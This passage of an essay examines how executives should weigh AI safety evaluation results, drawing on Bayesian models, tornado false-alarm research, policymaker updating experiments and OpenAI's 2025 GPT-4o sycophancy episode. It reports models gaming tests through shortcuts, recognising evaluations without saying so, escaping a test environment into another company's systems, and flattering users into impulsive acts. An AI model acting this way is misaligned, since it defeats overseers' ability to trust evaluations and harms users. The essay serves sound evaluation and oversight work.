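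She could also ask for a second test. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, with the numbers above, a second flag from the same half-trusted test raises her belief to 19.8 per cent, just short of the threshold. If the second flag comes instead from an independent evaluator she trusts equally, her belief rises to 22.4 per cent and she delays. But two positive reports from the same instrument persuade a reader more than one each from two instruments when the reader has little trust in the instruments and a broken one would seldom give a positive report, because the repeated result is then good evidence that the instrument works.

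These figures assume that a broken test gives a new random answer each time. A faulty set of questions is more likely to repeat its mistake, and then the rerun adds little or nothing. Two evaluators who use the same questions are not independent either.

Bovens and Hartmann show that a second positive report from the same instrument, on a different consequence of a hypothesis, sometimes lowers confidence in that hypothesis. This happens most when the reader doubts the instrument, expects a broken one to always give positive reports, and thinks the consequences would be unlikely even if the hypothesis were true. An evaluator with little credibility may therefore become less convincing by reporting one alarming ability after another.

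Real assessments draw on many kinds of evidence. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that no single benchmark can determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, and proposes combining the evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities like the one Bovens and Hartmann use.

### What the model leaves out

The calculation treats trust as fixed before the result arrives, but trust also depends on the evaluator's record. Even with the fully trusted test, 70 per cent of flags are false alarms. Each delay was the right choice at the time, but an executive who mainly remembers the unnecessary ones may start ignoring flags. Roulston and Smith model users who respond less often as false alarms increase. In their simplest version, when protection costs much less than the loss, the best probability threshold for issuing a warning rises from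 near zero to about 58 per cent. They prefer forecasters to report probabilities, because a warning alone depends on hidden assumptions about the user's costs and patience. An AI evaluator who reports only "flagged" makes the same assumptions.

The model also assumes that the executive updates by Bayes' rule, but people may weigh welcome and unwelcome results differently. And it has only one decision-maker. If two executives both start at 5 per cent, and one trusts the test at 90 per cent and the other at 50, the flag raises their estimates to 25 and 13 per cent, on opposite sides of the threshold. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, show that differences in initial trust can make people's beliefs diverge even when their prior views don't bias how they read the evidence. A committee in that position would do better to discuss the test's error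 rates than the AI model's dangers.

Finally, the model includes only one decision, whether to release or delay. Jewson, Scher and Messori's *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* extends the weather rule to users who can wait for a better forecast before they commit. An executive might likewise release to a few customers while a second evaluator works. The first flag would then matter even though it didn't cause a delay, because she would interpret the second result from a starting belief of 13 per cent instead of 5.

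## Why decision-makers distrust a result

Studies of officials who read research for their work suggest how an executive might come to trust an AI test at 50 per cent.

Carol Weiss and Michael Bucuvalas published the best known of these studies, *Truth Tests and Utility Tests*, in 1980. They interviewed 155 decision-makers in federal, state and local mental health agencies in the US. Each decision-maker read summaries of two real studies from a pool of 50, rated each study on a long list of characteristics, and said how likely they would be to take it into account at work. Weiss and Bucuvalas then looked at which ratings tended to go together and which predicted usefulness.

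Carol Weiss and Michael Bucuvalas concluded that officials put research to two tests. The truth test is whether the research is sound and fits what the reader already knows. The utility test is whether it gives her something she can do, or a reason to rethink current policy. Relevance to her own work also mattered. Within the truth test, soundness could partly make up for a poor fit with what she knew, and a good fit could partly make up for weaker methods. Soundness therefore counted most when the results clashed with her expectations. Somewhat surprisingly, officials also tended to rate studies that challenged current policy as more useful.

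An alarming report about a new model will surprise an executive who has used it for weeks without trouble. She will probably read the methods section more closely than she would if the report were reassuring.

*Social scientists and decision makers look at the usefulness of mental health research* (Weiss and Weiss, 1981) compared 155 decision-makers with 100 social scientists and found that the two groups judged research in much the same ways, although the social scientists had expected them to differ. This suggests that decision-makers' scrutiny does not simply come from misunderstanding research.

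*Predicting research use in a public health policy environment* (Zardo and Collie, 2014) surveyed 372 staff at two Australian injury-compensation agencies, and 39 per cent said they had used academic research in a decision in the past year. The strongest predictor of use was whether they found research relevant to their daily work. The odds of use were about 12 times as high for those who did as for those who did not, though the plausible range ran from under 3 to 55. People who already use research may also come to see it as relevant, so the survey can't show which comes first.

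### Whether the test resembles real use

In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) give an early account of how people who work with AI apply the truth test. In September 2024 they interviewed 19 people in the United States about benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. Eight worked in research, eight in product development or investment, and three in policy.

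Researchers and people in product and policy work all used benchmarks to compare models. Researchers often needed nothing more, and one said that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. People in product and policy work wanted further evidence before an important decision. For them, a low score could stop a model from being deployed, but a high score was not enough to secure its deployment. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" because it could end a project. Another interviewee became nervous when colleagues called a model ready to launch because of a benchmark. A software developer, however, had never seen anyone launch or hold back a model because of one.

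The interviewees complained mainly that benchmarks did not test what users would do. One engineer compared a score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but poor for comparing two people's health. A doctoral student working on medical AI had found that multiple-choice scores did not reflect how models performed in clinical settings. Several interviewees built their own tests instead, and one company gave up on automated tests and inspected its model's output by hand.

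The interviews covered nineteen people, some of them recruited through one another, so they cannot show how common these views are. Many tests at the time still consisted of questions and answers, whereas testers now often give a model tools and a long task. The interviews also mostly concerned useful abilities. With a dangerous ability, a success is often more informative than a failure, because it shows that the model can do the task in at least one setting, while a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough.

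OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators, published in May 2026, cites a simulated network attack in which the UK AI Security Institute let models process 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) instead of 10 million. Performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising. A test limited to 10 million tokens would have made the models look safer than they were.

Scores can also be too high, which gives decision-makers reason to doubt them. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in the test, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

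The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which testers call evaluation awareness. Recent models often do so and seldom mention it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank analysis, reports that one Claude model identified most of the evaluations in a British government test but disclosed this in only a small share of interactions. It did both more often than its predecessor. If a model behaves well because it has detected a test, a clean safety result is weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

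Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead developers to remove its abilities or block its release, and the model still answered correctly. But in about half the samples, its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test. A reader can reasonably be somewhat reassured by the answers and still want other evidence. Evaluation awareness can also make alarming results less convincing, because a model might treat an obviously staged scenario as a game and misbehave in ways it would not in real use.

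Even a realistic test may have been run on a different version from the one customers use. Customers use a model together with hidden instructions, filters and software that routes their requests, and companies update all of these. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed public documentation from seven developers and six hosting companies for three things: a version label on the model that testers had evaluated, a matching label that users could see, and an account of which changes would lead to a new evaluation. None of the 13 companies provided all three.

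The researchers also tested live systems and found that behaviour varied with the company hosting the model, the language of the request and the date. Without version labels, they could not tell what caused the differences. A regulator or customer therefore has good reason to doubt a result, but the developer's own executive has much less, because her engineers can tell her what changed between the test and the release.

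### The evaluator's time, access and money

An evaluator may have the right test but too little time or access to run it. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they now had days to study a model before release, down from weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Several testing teams often had to share one connection to the model. The developer capped how much they could use it, so they reached the limit before they could run a large test.

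Good test material is also expensive. A company asked the evaluation firm EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular security benchmark, one in which models must attack serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said that building it responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

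These limits matter most when the testers find nothing. If three people with a capped connection fail to break a safeguard in four days, a patient attacker may still break it in a month. The shortage of time is no reason to doubt a successful break.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on companies' "good side" because companies give them access voluntarily. He attributed the short windows and capped connections to this dependence. Some evaluators also depend on developers for money. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that developers ran most of the evaluations in system cards themselves. Developers tended to use the same few outside evaluators, some of which took money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. The rest of the funding came largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was more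 concentrated than chance would explain.

The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, and it doesn't show that money changed any result. But it gives readers grounds to ask which way an evaluator might lean. An evaluator who hopes to be invited to test the next model has a reason to word a bad result mildly, so an alarming report from that evaluator is more believable. An executive may suspect a group whose donors worry about AI risk of exaggerating bad results. Concentrated funding also makes agreement between evaluators weaker evidence, since three groups that share a donor, a method and former colleagues provide fewer than three independent opinions.

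### What false alarms do to trust

Readers also judge a warning by what happened after earlier ones. The closest measurements come from tornado warnings in the United States. About three in four of these are false alarms, meaning no tornado appears in the warned area during the warned period.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter compared areas with more and fewer false alarms, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and controlling for other factors. Where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12 to 29 per cent higher and expected injuries were 14 to 32 per cent higher. They found that forecasters who warned more readily would catch more tornadoes, but the extra false alarms would roughly cancel the benefit.

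Casualty figures don't show whether anyone ignored a warning. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed people within a month of a severe storm about what they had done. They estimated that residents' odds of having protected themselves were about 18 per cent lower where the county's share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher.

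Yet about 65 per cent of people rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of warnings were false in most of these areas. The frequency that people perceived also did not predict what they did. It is therefore hard to see how the actual rate could change their behaviour by making them distrust warnings. Some other difference between counties may explain part of the result, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution.

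A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), combined four surveys of about 4,160 people in the south-eastern states. It found that neither the actual share of false alarms in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Somewhat unexpectedly, people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. But an effect of actual false alarms may have been hard to detect, because warnings were usually right in so few places. In the average respondent's county nearly 88 per cent of warnings were false, and for about 30 per cent of respondents every local warning had been false.

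In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had volunteers decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. A computer aid advised them, and the researchers varied how often its advice was a false alarm. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, while slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included*, the study had 354 participants and the cry-wolf effect was moderate. Telling participants the probability of frost improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

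Inaccurate warnings probably make people less likely to act by reducing their trust in whoever issues them. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought the tornado warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. Missed tornadoes and false alarms both lowered trust, so an evaluator can't protect her reputation just by withholding warnings.

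A single mistake seems to do little damage to trust. In October 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and sent its first public alert to more than a million people. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner surveyed 1,043 people shortly afterwards for *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert* (2026) and found that most were still willing to follow the system's guidance. Respondents were less forgiving of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026), an overview of hazard research from New Zealand, concludes that when people understand the basis for a warning, false alarms generally don't reduce their response.

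Together, these studies suggest that frequent false alarms can reduce response somewhat, but that one or two usually will not. They fit AI testing imperfectly, because people can see that a tornado did not come, but an executive often can't tell whether an AI warning was false. If she releases the model and nothing happens for six months, the evaluator may have been wrong, or no capable attacker may have tried yet. If she delays and her engineers add a safeguard, she never learns what would have happened without it. In both cases she may wrongly remember the warning as a false alarm. If the evaluator had given her a probability, such as a 10 per cent chance of a serious break-in within a year, she would have been prepared for the likelier outcome of no break-in. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* found in experiments that people trusted tornado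 warnings with probabilities more than a plain outline of the warned area.

### Warnings as attempts to persuade

Political scientists who study war have a similar puzzle, known as the warning–response gap, in which experts warn that a conflict is coming and governments do little. *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) examines why officials accept some warnings and ignore or disbelieve others. It treats each warning as an attempt to persuade, which can succeed or fail because of its source, message or recipient. *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer, 2020) draws practical lessons from the three researchers' cases, which range from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014. Meyer thinks earlier writers exaggerated how many clear warnings governments had received and underestimated how hard it is to give a persuasive one.

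The most effective warners in these cases tended to know the decision-makers personally and to have a good record of earlier analysis. They understood what the decision-makers cared about and shared their broad political outlook. They also accepted some professional risk. Mukesh Kapila, a senior official, risked his career by warning about Darfur on BBC radio in 2004.

Meyer found many warnings too vague or too hedged. He advises experts to state how likely an event is, when it might happen and how bad it could be, to use the kinds of evidence the recipient trusts, and to suggest something the recipient can do today. In the invented case, the evaluator followed almost none of this advice. She gave the executive a success rate of 14 out of 50 but didn't say who might use the trick, what damage they could do, or which safeguard would stop them.

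People who warn of a threat can lose credibility if they recommend something politically unthinkable. British officials at first considered a lockdown like China's or Italy's inconceivable. Meyer thinks experts must sometimes push for such options anyway.

Decision-makers hear far more warnings than most experts realise, and many come with a request for money, so officials learn to ask what the person making a claim stands to gain. They also compare a new danger with one they remember. Early in 2020, European officials may have underestimated the coronavirus because they had planned for influenza, and many remembered that critics had accused Britain of overreacting to swine flu in 2009. An AI executive may similarly recall an earlier model that some people called too dangerous to release but that did little harm.

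Meyer's account is better at explaining why leaders believe a warning than at showing whether they should. A shared political outlook or a personal friendship with the executive makes a warner more persuasive, but not more accurate. An evaluator might follow all of Meyer's advice and win acceptance for a weak result, or ignore it and fail to persuade anyone of a strong one. Meyer thinks leaders share the responsibility. He wants them to let staff raise warnings without fear for their careers, question reassuring experts closely, and make clear who must decide whether to act. He also recommends scepticism when leaders explain why they did not believe a warning.

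### Which doubts are warranted

MacCoun reviewed the psychology of how people read research in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (1998) and noted that not every bias is improper. For example, a reader may reasonably give less weight to a study from a group with a poor record. It is harder to distinguish that kind of doubt from one that merely suits the reader.

Checking the direction of the error is useful because most weaknesses in AI tests make some results less believable and barely affect others. The table shows this for tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards.

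| Weakness | Result it mainly undermines | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Little time or a capped connection | Reassuring | A patient attacker may find what the testers missed |
| Too few tools or too small a budget for the model | Reassuring | The score understates what the model can do |
| The model recognises the test | Mostly reassuring | It may behave better than it would in use |
| The evaluator needs the developer's money or goodwill | Reassuring | The evaluator has a reason to be mild |
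| The evaluator's donors worry about AI risk | Alarming | The evaluator has a reason to be severe |
| The model exploits shortcuts or has seen the answers | Alarming | The score overstates what the model can do |
| The attack needs more skill or money than real attackers have | Alarming | The test overstates the danger |
| The released version differs from the tested one | Either | The change may have added or removed a safeguard |

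More of these weaknesses give reason to doubt a reassuring result than an alarming one. An executive who dismisses an alarming result because the evaluator had only four days has found a real flaw but drawn the wrong conclusion. The short time would be a good reason for doubt if the evaluator had found nothing. People inside a company may still raise this objection mostly against bad news, because they want a reason to dismiss it.

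A warranted doubt is also specific enough for someone to check. In the invented case, the executive may doubt that real attackers would use the trick. She can ask the evaluator how long it took to find, and ask her own security staff whether people are already sharing it online. If it took a specialist three weeks and nobody outside knows of it, she can reasonably lower her estimate of the near-term risk. If it is on a public forum, she no longer has grounds for the doubt. If she says only that "these tests are unreliable", she gives no one anything specific to check, and the complaint would apply equally to the favourable tests in her launch announcement.

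Even a warranted doubt rarely makes a finding worthless. METR's correction for GPT-5.4 cut the estimate by about half, to 6 hours, which was still informative. Distrust can also be warranted when no one is at fault, such as when an evaluator did good work on a version that the company later changed.

Decision-makers can also make the mistake of trusting a result too much. In Weiss and Bucuvalas's study, soundness mattered less when results matched expectations. A clean safety test usually matches the expectations of the people who built the model, so they may accept it without asking whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

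### Embedded assessors and shared standards

Two proposals from 2026 aim to give decision-makers fewer reasons to doubt a result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper by researchers at the institute GovAI and elsewhere, recommends that outside evaluators work within a company, usually in its offices, with employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents. Inspectors in banking, nuclear power and meat production already work on site.

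The evidence so far comes from two short trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about, which shows that inside access can reveal new problems. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Even on site, the investigators could not query the model involved or reach some of the relevant data directly, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

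Embedding evaluators addresses several of the doubts. They can study live systems rather than an earlier copy, follow up a surprising result the same afternoon, and ask an engineer what changed last week. They also get to know the people who will read their findings, which Meyer found helpful. Embedding helps less with decisions about releasing a model to the public, because the proposal focuses on how companies use AI internally.

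Evaluators still depend on the company, and their dependence may increase. An evaluator who shares an office with the company's staff has more to lose by offending them, and outsiders may doubt her independence. As safeguards, the paper proposes that the company agree to the terms in advance, and that evaluators keep editorial control and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive details but not unfavourable results, and evaluators would say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such assessments. As long as the commitment is voluntary, a company can decline to invite a troublesome evaluator back. A law requiring audits could prevent this.

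Shared reporting standards address other doubts. In its May 2026 guidance, OpenAI asks evaluators to say whether a test supports a claim about what the model can do at its best, how well a safeguard holds, or how two models compare. OpenAI also asks them to describe the exact system tested, the tools and budget allowed, and how they looked for shortcuts, refusals, leaked answers, faulty tasks and deliberate underperformance. An executive who suspects a particular flaw can then look up whether the evaluator checked for it.

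This would have made a difference to METR's estimate for GPT-5.4. A reader who saw both figures, and which successes METR had excluded, could decide how strict to be, rather than only whether to accept or distrust "13 hours".

Any evaluator can adopt standards of this kind with little effort and without an invitation. The standards don't give evaluators more time or access, but they do make a shortage of either visible. OpenAI also leaves open how outsiders should evaluate a model's tendency to pursue goals its developers did not intend, which is where evaluation awareness causes the most trouble. The company also has an interest in the rules it proposes. It asks evaluators who measure its models' abilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding tool. The request has a good technical basis, because many customers use the models through Codex and a cruder set-up could understate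 what the models can do. A regulator concerned about conflicts of interest may still prefer to hear that from someone who doesn't sell the model.

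## How good news and bad news are weighed

An executive who trusts an evaluator may accept a result but give it the wrong weight. She may change her mind more after a result she hoped for than after one she feared, which psychologists and economists call asymmetric updating. She may also react to a rough estimate almost as strongly as to a precise one. Vivalt and Coville (2023) call this error variance neglect in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*

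The weight someone gives a test result is how far they move their estimate towards it, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Suppose an executive expects a trick to defeat her model's safeguards in 20 per cent of tries. A test finds 10 per cent, and she lowers her estimate to 13 per cent. She has moved 7 of the 10 points towards the result, so she gave this good news a weight of 0.7. If a result of 30 per cent would have raised her estimate only to 23 per cent, her weight for bad news is 0.3. If the two tests are equally good, she has no statistical reason to weigh their results differently.

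The weight someone should give a test result depends on how uncertain she was beforehand and how uncertain the result is. In the standard formula, the weight is the variance of her estimate divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the result. If her estimate has a standard deviation of 10 points and the test has a standard error of 5, the weight is 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8. With a standard error of 20, it is 100/(100 + 400), or 0.2. Someone who neglects variance might use 0.6 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

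This error is more serious when a test is small. In the invented case, 14 successes in 50 tries are consistent with a true success rate of about 17 to 42 per cent. With 140 successes in 500 tries, the range would shrink to about 24 to 32 per cent.

### The development bank experiments

Between 2017 and 2019, Vivalt and Coville tested 400 people by video call and at workshops and headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, meaning government programme officers, evaluation specialists and mid-level ministry staff. Ministers often have no time to read research and may rely on briefings from people like these. 40 per cent were policy practitioners, such as operational staff at the two banks and at aid agencies, and the rest were researchers.

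Each participant considered two programmes, one that paid families who met certain conditions and one that provided school meals. School enrolment was 90 per cent, and the participant used sliders to assign probabilities to the possible effects of each programme. She then saw bar charts of results from two invented studies, which included an outlier two percentage points above or below her own estimate. The experiment randomised whether the outlier was good or bad news, and whether the charts showed narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none. She then set the sliders again.

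Good news roughly doubled the odds that a participant would move more than halfway towards the new results. The average weight was also 0.17 higher for good news, but this gap depends on which answers the analysis includes. Only 55 per cent of the weights fell between 0 (no movement) and 1 (moving all the way to the new results). The rest came from participants who moved away from the results or past them, in some cases perhaps because they handled the sliders clumsily. Among the answers between 0 and 1, the gap shrank to 0.08, which could be due to chance.

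The evidence for variance neglect was weaker. Participants responded less to the width of the intervals than Bayes' rule requires, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of three analyses.

At the start, policymakers expected the largest effects and researchers the smallest, with practitioners in between. Policymakers were also more certain than researchers, although they knew the programmes less well. As a group, their estimates resembled the spread of results in 36 real studies of cash transfers, so their optimism was not obviously wrong. But many of them were too sure of their own estimates.

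Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in how policymakers, practitioners and researchers responded to new evidence. The typical participant updated as if each result were 0.23 percentage points better than it was. The figure was 0.52 for policymakers, 0.22 for practitioners and 0.18 for researchers, but the experiment included so few policymakers that it could have missed a real difference. Vivalt and Coville suggest that the groups started with different beliefs because they had seen different evidence.

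Both errors were modest. In a simulation, a typical participant who read six studies would expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points, where Bayes' rule gives 4.1. She would also be too confident, with a 95 per cent range of 2.2 points instead of 3.2. Further studies corrected this only slowly, and some error remained after nearly 50.

In another part of the experiment, 308 participants divided a small real budget between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's allocation, chosen by lottery. This time the results they saw came from real evaluations. Participants who saw effects one point larger for cash transfers gave that programme 7.1 percentage points more of the budget. Those who saw wide intervals gave it 8.4 points less and moved most of that money into research. By Vivalt and Coville's rough calculation, they would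 have cut the programme's share by 14.5 points if they had read the intervals correctly, so "neglect" here means that they noticed the uncertainty but gave it too little weight.

How evaluators present uncertainty seems to matter. In a follow-up, 877 online workers bid tokens for study results of varying precision before guessing a programme's effect. Someone who followed Bayes' rule would have bid about 40 tokens for the most precise result and 5 for the least precise. Workers bid 22 and 17 when they saw confidence intervals, and 26 and 15, a little closer to the ideal, when they saw sample sizes. They also bid more for a 99 per cent interval than for a 95 per cent interval that carried the same information, which suggests that many did not understand intervals.

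*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2019), a study in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, found that mayors and other officials would pay to learn the results of evaluations, changed their beliefs when they heard them and valued larger studies more. An AI evaluator may therefore convey uncertainty better by writing "14 of 50 tries" than by writing "28 per cent" and adding an interval.

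### Whether good news generally counts for more

The asymmetry disappears in some experiments and reverses in at least one. In *Belief updating*, Barron tested for it with only money at stake. A computer chose between two urns, one with five blue balls and three red, the other with three blue and five red. The 222 participants, in London and Berlin, knew the starting odds and watched five draws from the chosen urn. After each draw, they estimated the probability that it was the mostly blue urn. If the odds start even, one blue ball should raise that estimate to 62.5 per cent.

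In Barron's experiment, some participants received £10 if the balls came from the mostly blue urn and 10p if they came from the other, so a blue ball was good news. Other participants received the same amount either way, so a blue ball only told them which urn was more likely. Both groups updated their beliefs alike, and those with money at stake treated good and bad news the same. On average, participants came close to Bayes' rule. Individuals varied a great deal in how strongly they reacted, but Barron found no sizeable group that favoured good news. He also paid participants for accuracy. Vivalt and Coville did not, because they feared that officials would worry about giving a wrong answer.

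Coutts (2017), in *Good News and Bad News are Still News*, found the opposite asymmetry. He asked 326 people at New York University to estimate the chances of four events, including two rolls of dice and their own score landing in the top 15 per cent on a quiz. They then received three signals about each event, each with a two-thirds chance of being true. For about half the events, a participant also stood to win $80 if the event had happened. On a scale where 1 is the weight Bayes' rule prescribes, participants gave 0.59 to signals that the event had happened and 0.79 to signals that it had not.

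The gap was about as large for neutral events, in which participants had no stake, so pessimism probably doesn't explain it. Coutts suggests that the mix of signals explains part of it. Because the events were unlikely, 63 per cent of the signals were negative, and participants tended to give too little weight to whichever kind they saw less often. When two of the three signals were positive, they gave more weight to the positive ones. Without the neutral events, Coutts could easily have mistaken the gap for a bias against good news.

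Vivalt and Coville had no neutral comparison of this kind, and a larger effect was always the good news. Their participants also rarely gave estimates below zero. Someone who expected a gain of one point and saw a result of minus one could not lower her estimate much unless she believed that school meals keep children out of school. Reasonable background knowledge could therefore produce some of the asymmetry.

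Barron also counted the economics experiments that tested for asymmetric updating. Three found stronger reactions to good news, three found stronger reactions to bad news, and five, including his own, found no difference. Results were mixed even when people received news about their own intelligence or looks, where wishful thinking seems most likely.

Psychologists have found the asymmetry much more consistently, mainly by asking people to estimate their own chances of misfortunes such as illness or robbery and then telling them the average. Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that much of this asymmetry could be a statistical artefact. For example, a woman might put her own risk of robbery at 10 per cent and other people's at 40 per cent, then learn that the average is 30 per cent. A researcher who compares the average with her estimate of her own risk would record this as bad news, even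 though the average is lower than she had thought.

Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that the asymmetry held in two earlier studies that sorted the news by what participants believed about the average person. They found it again in a new experiment on everyday events over the coming month. They were defending their own earlier work, but their data addressed the specific objection.

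The evidence doesn't support a general rule that people discount bad news, so an observer can't assume that an executive who changes her mind only a little after an alarming result is biased. Executives may still favour good news about their own models. An executive may see a model as her own achievement, which makes the news partly about herself, and nobody in these experiments was judging a product they had built. Participants in the urn and quiz experiments also knew exactly how reliable each signal was. Someone reading an AI evaluation has to judge its reliability herself, so her preferences have more room to influence her, although experiments with vaguer starting beliefs have also produced mixed results.

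Underreaction can leave a decision unchanged even when people underreact equally to good and bad news. In the earlier example of a fully trusted test, a flag multiplied the odds of a hazard by 8 and took the executive past her threshold of 20 per cent. If she gives the flag three-quarters of its proper weight, it multiplies the odds by 8^0.75, or about 4.8, which puts her almost exactly at the threshold. If she gives it 0.59 of its proper weight, her belief reaches only 15 per cent and she releases the model. Coutts's participants left their estimates unchanged after 41 per cent of signals.

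### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI had to weigh good and bad news about an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to its later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

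OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company had several kinds of evidence before launch, and only its safety tests had a formal power to stop the update.

| Evidence | What it showed | Role in the decision | What OpenAI promised |
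|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests, mostly for malicious use | No reported problem | Could block the launch | To let problems of behaviour and personality block a launch too |
| Tests of hallucination and deception | No reported result | Mostly tracked progress | To let these problems block a launch |
| Automated tests of behaviour and usefulness | Generally good | Supported the launch | Broader and deeper tests |
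| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | Tipped the decision | Better measures of behaviour |
| Experts trying the model by hand | Some said that it "felt" slightly off | No formal power to block | More weight, even against good numbers |
| Test for sycophancy | No such test in the launch process | None | To add one |

OpenAI considered holding the update back because experts were uneasy, but users' reactions persuaded it to launch. It later called the decision "the wrong call". It also promised to offer some updates first to volunteers who would give direct feedback, and to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

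OpenAI did start to measure sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, gives scores on a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the model that succeeded it scored 0.052. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying ones. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, written for an update that October, describes new test sets, including one on emotional reliance. These documents show that OpenAI built the tests. They don't show whether it has kept its harder promise, to let an expert's unease stop a launch even when the numbers look good.

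### What the case is evidence of

OpenAI's decision to launch the update may have been wishful thinking, but the facts fit a habit of trusting numbers over impressions at least as well. The welcome evidence consisted of numbers and the unwelcome evidence was a few people's impression, so a company with that habit would have made the same choice without any preference for good news. An update that testers loved but trial users disliked would separate the two explanations, because launching it would suggest wishful thinking and holding it back would suggest deference to numbers. OpenAI's own lesson, that it should be critical of metrics that conflict with hands-on testing, favours the second explanation, though a company may also find it more comfortable to admit trusting numbers too much than wishful thinking.

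Whatever the motive, OpenAI gave the user trial too much weight as evidence about sycophancy. People tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model would probably do well in such a trial, perhaps better than a sound one. The good result was therefore little evidence against sycophancy, and may even have been evidence of it. It was a reason to expect satisfied users, but not a reason to dismiss what the testers had noticed. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely but had the same flaw.

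The testers' warning seems stronger in hindsight than it was. OpenAI said that they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Like a flag from an automated test, such a remark is weak evidence of a problem if testers also make it about many updates that turn out fine. OpenAI did not say how often its testers' concerns had proved unfounded, and companies seldom publish post-mortems on false alarms.

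A company can also reasonably take more risk with an update it can withdraw within days. But a rollback does not undo an impulsive decision a user has already made with the model's encouragement.

Some employees remember a clearer warning. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff. Three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created an internal Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. Four said that trial users had been more likely to return daily to that version, which was commercially valuable as well as a sign of approval. In this account, the team had identified the problem before the launch, but the company gave more weight to the metrics.

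Both accounts can be true, since staff may discuss a problem in a chat channel without recording it in the formal test results. If the people who approved the launch heard only that the model felt slightly off, they underrated a vague warning. If they heard that it was sycophantic, they overruled a specific warning about a danger that OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged. Either way, OpenAI could have had a test for sycophancy ready, because its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

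A tester can make an impression harder to dismiss by attaching an example. Soon after the launch, a user jokingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential". Ten such exchanges, alongside the previous version's answers to the same questions, would have given the decision-makers evidence they could count.

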